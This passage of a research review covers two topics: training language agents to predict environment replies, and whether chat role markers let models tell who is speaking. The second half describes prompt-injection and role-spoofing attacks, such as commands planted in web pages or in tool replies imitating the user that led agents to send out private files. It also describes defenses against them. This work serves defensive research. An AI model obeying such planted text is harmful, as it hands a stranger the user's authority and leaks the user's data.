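Two unrelated directions in a space with billions of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the gradients' early agreement needs more explanation than its disappearance. Perhaps the model first learns from both kinds of token what a terminal session looks like, and predicting a command and predicting its result then become separate skills.

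In a separate test on 300 held-out sessions, the action-only model predicted terminal output worse than the base model at most positions in the text. The model trained on observations predicted it better than the base model. Part of that gain came from a fixed header that begins every reply, but the model also got better at predicting error messages and other variable text.

Reinforcement learning on actions can also make a model worse at predicting observations. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on 256 unseen cases from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The model picked the real next observation from eight candidates 28% of the time before training, 22% after GRPO, and 42% after GRPO with a prediction loss. *ECHO* found that GRPO barely changed prediction, perhaps because its environment was different or its models were larger.

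Zhang and colleagues propose that this loss of prediction could harm the agent by reducing its exploration. During GRPO, the model trained on observations moved less from its starting point and kept more entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The extra entropy appeared in the arguments, flags and file paths of a command rather than at its start, where the model chooses a program. In one task, the agent had to start a virtual machine whose default memory was too small. The successful attempt tried 128, 512 and then 1,024 megabytes, a sequence that none of the lower-entropy models' attempts contained.

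A developer could get more varied attempts more easily by raising the sampling temperature, which makes less probable tokens more likely. Zhang and colleagues raised the action-only model's temperature to match the other model's entropy, and the gap at pass@16 remained. Entropy is also a poor predictor of success, since their *ECHO* runs at 8B had the most entropy but did not solve the most tasks. The data are consistent with a link between prediction and exploration, but no experiment changes one while holding the other fixed.

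### Choosing what to predict

Much of an environment's output is unpredictable for reasons unrelated to the agent's action. For example, WebShop, a simulated online shop, prints a random-looking identifier beside each product, which a model cannot learn to predict. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* presents PaW, a method that changes the prediction loss in three ways to deal with such text.

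The first change is to skip the replies to routine actions. PaW estimates the entropy of each action as the average negative log-probability of its tokens, and trains only on the replies to the 75% of actions with the highest estimates. An agent that is always nearly certain to look up the city the user named loses little by not training on the reply, but when it is undecided between two tools, the reply shows what the chosen one does.

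PaW also replaces the cross-entropy loss on the remaining replies. Cross-entropy pushes up a token of probability $p$ in proportion to $1-p$, so the push is strongest for tokens that the model can't predict at all. PaW instead uses a loss of $1-p$ per token, which gives a push of $p(1-p)$, and it drops every token whose probability is already above 0.2. The table shows the push calculated from these formulas for four probabilities.

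| Probability of the correct token | Push with cross-entropy | Push with PaW's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |

Cross-entropy puts most of its weight on product identifiers and similar noise, while PaW's loss puts most of its weight on tokens with probabilities somewhat below 0.2. The researchers checked 1,000 of the lowest-probability tokens in WebShop and classed 81% as noise, mostly product identifiers, and only 0.2% as important to the task.

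PaW sets the weight of the prediction loss separately for each group of attempts. The weight is 1 minus the ratio of the group's average reward to the maximum reward, so it is 1 when every attempt in the group fails and 0 when every attempt succeeds.

With Qwen2.5-1.5B, PaW raised GRPO's success rate from 70.0% to 77.9% on ALFWorld and from 60.6% to 68.6% on WebShop, averaged over three training runs. With cross-entropy as the prediction loss and the rest of the method unchanged, the rates were 68.5% and 57.2%, slightly worse than GRPO alone. This is the strongest sign in the four studies that simply training an agent to predict replies with cross-entropy can fail.

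The loss weight may explain some of the conflict with *ECHO*, which uses cross-entropy and reports gains. PaW's weight starts near 1 for a model that fails most of its attempts, about 20 times *ECHO*'s 0.05, and some *ECHO* runs collapsed at 0.2. The two methods scale their losses somewhat differently, so the weights are only roughly comparable, but a fair test of cross-entropy in PaW would also have included a much lower weight.

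Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) complicate this explanation in *TAPO*, where they use cross-entropy at full strength in the same two environments and still report gains. After every fourth GRPO update, they give the model a separate update that trains it to predict the observations in the attempts it has just made. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, success rose from 56.8% to 66.2% on WebShop and from 72.8% to 76.4% on ALFWorld. Every interval from 2 to 20 GRPO updates gave a better WebShop result than GRPO alone, though the gain at 20 was under three points.

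Their method also changes the context in which the model predicts. In a new prompt, they tell the model that it is modelling the environment, give it the current observation and the action, and ask for the next observation. That observation, which was part of the original transcript, becomes the model's answer, and an ordinary mask on the prompt excludes everything else from the loss. A separate prompt should reduce the risk that Verma raised, that the model learns to invent tool output, but Li and colleagues don't compare it with predicting observations inside the original transcript.

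They did test how long the prediction training has to last, and applying it only early in the run doesn't seem to be enough. Using it for only the first 20 steps of reinforcement learning gave 59.1% on WebShop, and the first 40 gave 61.8%, against 66.2% for the whole run. Zhang and colleagues found something similar in fine-tuning. An 8B model that trained on observations for only the first 100 of 781 steps reached a pass@8 of 19.1 after GRPO, compared with 23.6 for the model that trained on them throughout.

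Two related proposals change the data instead of the loss. According to Zhang and colleagues, *Early Experience* (2025) collects additional interactions for the model to learn from before imitation and reinforcement learning, and *Agent-Authored World Modeling* (2026) replaces the environment's literal reply with a target that the agent writes, focused on its next decision. Li and colleagues report 93.6% on ALFWorld for their method with a 7B model and quote 82.8% for *Early Experience*, but they caution that the training differed. Their method also builds on GiGPO, a refinement of GRPO that reached 90.8% without a prediction loss.

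### Do the replies have to be the real ones?

A prediction loss might help for reasons that have little to do with the content of the replies. It adds a steady stream of gradients, and it might limit overfitting, as a loss on prompts seems to. PaW tested this by shuffling the observations so that each action's target was the reply to some other action, and by replacing the replies with random tokens.

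| Training of Qwen2.5-1.5B | ALFWorld success (%) | WebShop success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 70.0 | 60.6 |
| With the real replies | 77.9 | 68.6 |
| With shuffled replies | 72.2 | 61.2 |
| With random tokens | 69.8 | 60.8 |

Training on shuffled replies gave at most a small gain and training on random tokens gave none, so most of the benefit depends on pairing each action with its own result. This comparison is the best evidence that the models learn something about consequences, because it uses scores from after reinforcement learning, when the gain appears.

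Zhang and colleagues ran a similar control but report only scores measured after fine-tuning. Their 8B model scored 3.7 at pass@1 with shuffled observations and 7.9 with either the real ones or unrelated server logs in their place. The action-only model scored 9.2 at the same stage, so predicting observations had not yet produced a gain for the control to test. The low score with shuffled observations shows that false replies do damage, but not that true ones help.

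The damage from shuffling may also come from the context. If the model read the wrong replies in its transcript, it would learn that a command's output has nothing to do with the command. Consistent with this, it repeated exactly the same command after 76% of errors, compared with 52% for the model trained on real observations. PaW's control is cleaner because it attaches the wrong replies only to the prediction loss.

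In another of Zhang and colleagues' controls, models trained only on observations solved no tasks, although the base model had a pass@1 of 2.7. The same happened to a model that first learned to act and then trained only on observations. Without a loss on its actions, fine-tuning on the environment's replies can erase an agent's ability to act. *ECHO*'s reward-free runs avoided this, perhaps because they were short and the model was predicting replies to its own commands.

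### How far the results reach

None of the four studies trained a model with more than 14 billion parameters. Most of their tasks take place in a terminal, a simulated shop or a simulated house, where the reply follows fairly directly from the action. Search results are harder to predict, because they depend on facts that the query doesn't contain. On the seven question sets that the search-agent studies also used, PaW raised GRPO's average score by only 0.9 points for both a 3B and a 7B model. It raised GiGPO's by 3.0 and 1.7 points respectively, from lower starting scores.

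The largest gain in the four studies came where ordinary reinforcement learning had barely worked. With GRPO alone, Llama-3.2-3B had a success rate of 4.0% on WebShop, and adding PaW's loss raised it to 62.2%. Without the prediction loss, the model rarely succeeded and so had few rewards to learn from. With it, the model could learn from the first attempt, and once it began to succeed, it could learn from the rewards too. Qwen2.5-14B reached 74.7% on the same benchmark with GRPO alone, and the loss added 2.4 points. If the loss mainly helps a model get started, it should matter less for agents that already succeed often. The Terminal-Bench results can't settle this, because the best agent in either terminal study fails almost nine attempts out of ten.

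Research teams got different results from the same model and training method, which gives a sense of the noise. Li and colleagues and the PaW researchers both trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO alone, and their models scored 56.8% and 60.6% on WebShop. This 3.8-point gap is as large as some of the gains the studies report. Neither terminal study reports repeated training runs. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the time limit, their action-only 8B model before GRPO scored 7.9 instead of 9.2. More time is unlikely to make an agent worse, so this drop is probably noise, and the 1.3-point gap between their two 8B models at pass@1 could be too.

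Prediction training may also weaken a model's other abilities. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 59.1% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K correctly before training, 57.9% after GRPO on agent tasks, and 56.5% after GRPO with Li and colleagues' prediction steps. The drops are small, and the researchers tested only this benchmark.

Solving three more tasks within 16 attempts, as in Zhang and colleagues' 8B results, is useful when something can check each attempt, such as a test suite for code. An agent that sends an email or books a flight usually gets one attempt, and for that work the 8B results favour the ordinary mask, if they favour either.

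## Do role markers tell a model which words are its own?

A role marker works well as a cue for what to write next, so a chat model writes an assistant's reply after the assistant's marker. It is a weaker label for text already in the conversation. Models also use how the text sounds to identify the speaker, and when the sound and the marker conflict, several open models rely mostly on the sound. The marker has more influence when the text is neutral, but even then, only 13 of 25 open models in one study clearly distinguished messages under their own marker from other messages.

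### Two ways to tell who is speaking

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, distinguish two kinds of rule a model could use to identify the speaker. A content-based rule uses the style and meaning of a message. For example, a short request probably comes from the user, and a bare "4 degrees, rain" probably comes from a tool. This rule would work just as well without any markers. A structure-based rule infers the speaker from the tokens around a message.

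In many templates, a message opens with a special token that only the template can insert, followed by an ordinary word for the role, such as "user" or "tool". If someone types the special token's name into a message, the tokenizer breaks it into ordinary tokens. A model can therefore always identify the sender of any text by finding the last message-opening token before it and reading the role word that follows that token. Edelman and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can follow this structure-based rule. A model might instead use a less reliable one, such as taking the role from the nearest role word that seems to open a message.

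On ordinary conversations all these rules give the same answer, so ordinary training data can't tell the model which one to learn. The two-layer construction makes this concrete. It gives each word a score, the logarithm of how much more common the word is in users' messages than in tools' messages:

$$\ell(x)=\log\frac{D_u(x)}{D_t(x)}$$

A word that makes up 2% of users' words and 0.5% of tools' words scores log 4, or about 1.39. Let $C$ be the average score of the words in a message, and let $r$ be +1 if the marker says "user" and −1 if it says "tool". In simplified form, the model decides by the sign of

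$$z=(1-w)\,C+w\,r$$

where $w$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the marker, and a positive $z$ means "user". In ordinary data $C$ and $r$ nearly always have the same sign, so every value of $w$ gives the right speaker. Now suppose a tool returns text that reads like a request, with $C=1.2$ and $r=-1$ (invented figures). Then $z=1.2-2.2w$, and the model identifies the tool only if $w$ is above about 0.55.

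The usual loss mask does little to raise $w$, because the sender of an earlier message then affects the loss only by changing which reply is correct. If the message's style already shows which reply is correct, the model can fit the data without using the role marker.

### How training changes the rule

Edelman and colleagues observed this in a small network. Their artificial conversations consist of random words, with different word frequencies for users and tools. The assistant's word frequencies depend on whether a user or a tool spoke last, so the network has to infer which one did. In pretraining, every token counted in the loss, and 90% of the conversations had no markers. The rest labelled each speaker with ordinary tokens. Instruction tuning then added special tokens and applied the loss only to the assistant's words.

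After instruction tuning, the network was nearly perfect on ordinary conversations. But when the words in a tool's message appeared at the frequencies typical of user messages, it replied as if the message came from the user. Its attention, which shows which earlier tokens it drew on, was almost entirely on nearby words rather than the role markers.

The researchers then trained the network on conversations that paired such misleading words with correct replies. The network learned to resist the misleading words by attending to markers, but it also began to treat ordinary text that looked like a marker as a real one, which it had not done before. No fine-tuning example contained an imitation marker, so the fine-tuning did not train the network to tell real markers from imitations. These results come from 64 training runs, and a three-layer network behaved similarly.

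They checked the pattern in a full-sized model with a test called "Who Said What", in which the model reads a conversation and answers a yes-or-no question about whether a quoted snippet came from a tool. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3.5-27B on messages with misleading content and another on messages with imitation markers, then tested both copies on held-out kinds of misleading content and imitation markers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

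| Test conversation | Before fine-tuning | Trained on misleading content | Trained on imitation markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Misleading content | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Other imitation markers | 0 | 36.2 | 100 |

Each copy learned to solve the problem it was trained on but improved little or not at all on the other. Commercial models also differ in the cues they use. Gemini 3.6 Flash rarely failed on misleading content but did fail on imitation markers, while GPT-5.4 failed more often on misleading content than on imitation markers. Edelman and colleagues caution that the scores seem to depend on the exact wording of the question, so the comparison between commercial models is rough. The jump from 0 to 100 in Qwen is too large for wording to explain, and its test questions were worded differently from its training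 questions.

### When style and marker disagree

A model's answers about who said what may differ from how it represents the speaker internally. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured this representation directly with probes, which are simple classifiers that here predict a token's role from the model's internal state at that token.

A probe trained on real conversations could learn to detect writing style instead of role markers, because messages with user markers also sound like users. Ye and colleagues avoided this by taking 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and placing every passage under system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool markers in turn. Since the words stayed the same, the probe could learn only from the marker's effect on the model's internal state. They kept only probes that were accurate on both new neutral passages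 and real, correctly marked conversations. Markers therefore have a clearly detectable effect on the model's internal state when the text gives no hint of the speaker.

They then took 200 conversations that began with real users' messages and had each model write its own replies. They ran each conversation once with the correct markers and once with everything inside a single tool message. The table shows the average probability, in percent, that the probe gave to the role the text's style suggested.

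| Model | User's text, user marker | User's text, tool marker | Assistant's text, assistant marker | Assistant's text, tool marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7 | 87.6 | 96.8 | 85.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2 | 85.2 | 100.0 | 93.4 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1 | 78.7 | 99.8 | 97.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6 | 75.7 | 92.7 | 90.4 |

The tool marker lowered the scores by only 2 to 12 points, and the probe never gave the tool role more than 20%. If the marker had decided the role, the two columns for the tool marker would be near zero. Markers also made little difference to how the probe scored reasoning. In a conversation about growing tomatoes, gpt-oss-20b's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct markers, 83% with no markers and 85% inside a user message.

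A high score doesn't necessarily mean the model has made a mistake. Someone reading a chat log on a web page can tell which lines the customer wrote without thinking the customer is talking to them, and the probe may partly measure this kind of recognition. Ye and colleagues' best reply is that the scores predict behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file by planting a command in a web page, the agent complied 2% of the time when the command scored least like the user's words and 70% when it scored most like them. The command stayed the same but the text around it varied, and that text could have affected compliance in other ways. The score still predicted compliance after the researchers controlled for the role stated in the surrounding text.

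A linear probe also finds only one kind of representation, so a model could record the marker more accurately elsewhere. Ye and colleagues studied four models and concluded that style governs how models perceive roles. Gemini 3.6 Flash's resistance to misleading content suggests this isn't true of every model.

A template's boundaries therefore don't secure an agent by themselves. Agents read web pages, emails and files written by strangers, and a model that mistakes a stranger's text for the user's gives it the user's authority. Edelman and colleagues gave six commercial models instructions in simulated office work, sometimes from the user and sometimes through a tool's reply that imitated the user. The models carried out the planted instructions 63% to 104% as often as the user's. The setup placed no restrictions on the planted text, unlike the benchmark's default.

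The software that runs the model has a record of who supplied each token, so it can check whether the model attributes each one to the right speaker. Edelman and colleagues trained probes on conversations made of random tokens and used them to flag any tool message that the model represented as another speaker's. On two open models, the probes caught more than 99% of the planted messages that had fooled the model, with no false alarms in the test set. They can't catch a planted instruction that doesn't imitate another speaker.

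### The same mistake under different markers

When the style of a text doesn't reveal its speaker, the role marker can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested whether a model is more willing to reject a false statement when it seems to come from someone else. They inserted a false step, such as "5 × 16 = 96", into a model's reasoning on a problem and kept only the tasks in which the model carried on for two turns without objecting. They then asked it to check its reasoning. In some conditions they also repeated the false step verbatim in a user message, a tool's reply or a memory block in a system message.

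A separate language model judged whether each response explicitly called the step wrong. The table shows the percentage that did, for five of the twelve combinations of model and task. Each figure is based on 30 tasks, and those in the last three columns are the reported starting rates plus the reported gains.

| Model and task | Own reasoning only | Repeated by the user | Repeated by a tool | Repeated in system memory |
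|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 16.7 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 70.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0.0 | 60.0 | 3.3 | 86.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0.0 | 93.3 | 26.7 | 76.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53.3 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b, arithmetic | 76.7 | 93.3 | 80.0 | 93.3 |

In ten of the twelve combinations, at least one outside role gave a statistically significant gain, and the best role added between 23 and 93 points. The tool role was the least dependable. It did almost nothing for Llama on arithmetic, possibly because templates handle tool messages very differently.

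Repeating a statement draws attention to it whatever the marker, but repetition alone explains little of the effect. When the researchers repeated the false step inside the model's own reasoning, the rate rose by only 6.7 points. With Qwen2.5-72B, they also separated the effect of a boundary from the effect of a role. The rate was 33.3% with plain brackets around the repeated step, 40.0% with unlabelled tags, and 70.0% with the memory block in a system message. Setting the step apart with unlabelled tags therefore accounts for about 23 points of the 53-point gain, and the system marker and the word "memory" together account for the other 30. The rate was lower when a nonsense word replaced "memory", so the system marker alone accounts for less than 30 points.

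The gains were in how often a model named the error. The models often reached the right answer without mentioning the false step, and the share of correct final answers changed little. The tasks were all ones where the model had already let the error pass, so the starting rates don't show how often models miss their own mistakes in general use. The researchers also wrote the false step themselves and put it under the model's marker, so this is a study of labels more than of authorship.

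On tasks it had solved correctly, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false step about 83% of the time when the step appeared in its own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when the same step came from an outside role. This resembles the problem that Ortega and colleagues described, in which a model treats its own actions as evidence because the expert's actions were reliable in the training data. In a typical transcript, the assistant's earlier steps are correct and the next step builds on them. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that instruction tuning gives a model much practice in responding to other people's messages and little in responding to its own reasoning. They trained no models, so this remains a hypothesis.

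### Which models set their own messages apart

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, looked inside 25 open models from 14 developers for differences when the same text appeared in different roles. They wrote 150 neutral descriptions of about 50 to 65 tokens, with no "I" or "you" and no instructions, and placed each one in an assistant message, a user message and a system message.

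Let $D_{AU}$ be the distance between a model's internal states for the same text as an assistant message and as a user message, and define $D_{AS}$ and $D_{US}$ in the same way for the other pairs. Then

$$R_A=\frac{D_{US}}{(D_{AU}+D_{AS})/2}$$

is small when the assistant version stands apart from the other two. If the user and system versions are 1 unit apart and the assistant version is 4 units from each, $R_A$ is 0.25. If all three are equally far apart, it is 1. The researchers calculated the same ratio for the user and system versions. A layer counted as marking the model's own messages if $R_A$ was the smallest of the three ratios in at least 80% of the 75 test texts, and a model counted if any layer after the first third did so.

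Thirteen of the 25 models met this standard. In the other twelve, the model's own message differed from an outside message no more than the two outside messages differed from each other. The mark doesn't come from the role words themselves. In Qwen3.8-27B, the words "assistant", "user" and "system" are almost equally far apart when they enter the network (a ratio of 0.98), but after the first layer the ratio on the message text is 0.26.

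Li and colleagues also asked the models who had written the message: "you", the user or the system. Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for its own messages and at most 0.07 for the others. Seven models could recognise their own messages in this way, and all seven were among the thirteen that marked them internally. If the two abilities were unrelated, this would happen with probability

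$$\binom{13}{7}\Big/\binom{25}{7}\approx 0.004$$

To test whether models rely on the mark to recognise their own messages, the researchers edited the internal states of six models. When they replaced eight directions per layer in an assistant message with the values from the same text as a user message, the rate at which models claimed the message as their own fell to 0.07 or less. The reverse edit made the models claim users' messages, though its strength varied from 9% to 126% of the original gap. The researchers also used a number-guessing game in which the right move depends on who wrote an earlier message, but no one asks the model who wrote it. The edits changed the model's role in the game as predicted, so models use the mark for more than answering questions about authorship.

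The models may partly be recognising the template's formatting. Qwen3.8-27B's template puts an empty reasoning block only in earlier assistant messages. When the block was removed, the probability of "you" for the model's own messages fell from 0.79 to 0.10 if the model answered directly, although it still claimed 63% of them if it could reason first. Comparisons between developers are also confounded by language, because models from Chinese developers read Chinese texts and the others read English ones. The study didn't include tool messages, which matter most to an agent.

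This study and Ye and colleagues' study both tested the gpt-oss models, and their results seem to conflict. gpt-oss-20b identified 77% of the neutral messages under its own marker as its own, yet its internal states followed the style of the text when the researchers put assistant-like text inside a tool message. The weighted rule above can account for both results. Neutral text makes $C$ close to zero, so even a small weight on the marker decides the speaker, while text in a strong style can outweigh the marker.

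### Putting the role into the input

A developer could try to make a model rely more on role markers by giving it more training examples. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, show how this can fail. In one experiment they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to give system messages priority over users' messages, then gave it restrictions along with a sentence that lifted them. The model should have obeyed that sentence in the system message and ignored it in the user's message. Before fine-tuning, the model refused 100% of requests when the sentence came from the user and 74% when it came from the system message. After fine-tuning, it refused 99.8% and 99.2%. It had learned to ignore the sentence and relied less on which message it came from.

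They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 harmless examples. The system message set a task, such as classifying a question, and the user's message could be read as a question to classify or one to answer. The correct reply always applied the system message's task to the user's message. The model became much better at resisting attempts to override the system message, but its replies hardly changed when the researchers swapped the contents of the two messages. It had learned to follow certain kinds of task regardless of which role marker they appeared under. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised its resistance on four tests from 33–90% to 72–96%.

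The improved model had another shortcut, which was to give special authority to words near the start of the text. In one test, the system message asked whether the user's text contained a password. Adding a few general sentences before this instruction cut accuracy from 100% to below 50%. Moving the instruction away from the start, by inserting empty tokens or changing only its position numbers, also made the model treat it less as an instruction. Similarly, Ye and colleagues' probes found that text looked less like a system message the later it came, and extra system markers didn't help. Wang and colleagues regard fixing one shortcut at a time as an endless task.

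Their remedy uses the position number that a transformer receives with every token. They leave the system message's numbers alone and add a fixed amount $d$ to every number from the user's marker onward. If the system message ends at position 8 and $d$ is 500 (an invented value), the user's message starts at 509 instead of 9, and the order within each message stays the same. The shift affects how the model processes every token of the user's message, while a marker is only a few tokens at its start. Wang and colleagues report substantial improvements, but they studied conversations with one system message and one user message. In a long agent transcript, a gap would show where a message begins but not whose message it is.

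Another remedy labels every token with its source. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, start from the fact that a model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. "Oslo" in the user's question and "Oslo" in the call to get_weather begin as the same vector. Wu and colleagues add a second vector that depends on the source:

$$e_m=E^{\text{tok}}[x_m]+E^{\text{seg}}[h_m]$$

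Here $x_m$ is the token and $h_m$ is 0 for the system, 1 for the user, 2 for outside data and 3 for the model's own output. The two copies of "Oslo" now enter the network with different vectors. Fine-tuning trains the four segment vectors along with the rest of the model, and if each has 4,096 entries, they add only 16,384 parameters. The labels $h_m$ contain the same information a developer uses to build a loss mask. The mask uses it only to choose training targets, while the segment vectors give it to the model as input.

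Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models with 8 and 13 billion parameters, with and without the source vectors. The vectors raised average resistance to planted instructions and similar attacks by up to 15.75% on one benchmark and 18.68% on the other, and instruction-following stayed the same or improved. They trained and tested only on conversations with a single reply, so the results don't show whether the labels keep working through a long series of tool calls. *ASIDE* (2025) also changes the model's design to separate instructions from data.

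An outsider can type text that looks like a marker but can't change a token's position number or source vector, because the software assigns them. The model still has to learn to rely on these signals. In ordinary training data, the source vector and the marker both agree with the style of the text, so the model can fit the data without preferring the source vector. Wu and colleagues found gains even without adversarial examples in the training data, which suggests that a model uses a signal on every token more readily than one at the start of a message. Edelman and colleagues point out that the studies of such remedies didn't test them against imitation markers.

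### Where the division holds

Whether a template imposes a split between agent and environment depends on whether one looks at the developer's records or at the model. The records separate the two exactly, because the software tracks which tokens the model sampled. The model, however, can serve as a policy without being able to tell which parts of the history were its own.

A model learns its own version of the split between its words and other text, and training shapes its writing more directly than its reading. Training puts loss on what follows the assistant's marker, so that marker strongly affects what the model writes. The user's marker also has a strong effect, even in models that probably never trained on user messages during fine-tuning. The method of having chat models write users' questions relies on this effect. No loss directly rewards a model for correctly identifying who wrote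 earlier text. Qwen3.8-27B marks its own messages, while the older Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-27B do not, despite having the same architecture, so training must account for some of the variation. Li and colleagues conjecture that the mark comes from reinforcement learning in agent software, where a model benefits from keeping its own records apart from everything else.

The loss mask may also influence how a model reads. Ye and colleagues suggest that masking users' words lets the model represent them purely for understanding, without also having to predict the next word. None of the four 2026 studies compared real models trained with and without a mask, so they can't show whether or how masking affects the model's sense of who is speaking. Until that is clear, a developer who needs to know whether an instruction really came from the user should check the software's records rather than rely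 on the model.
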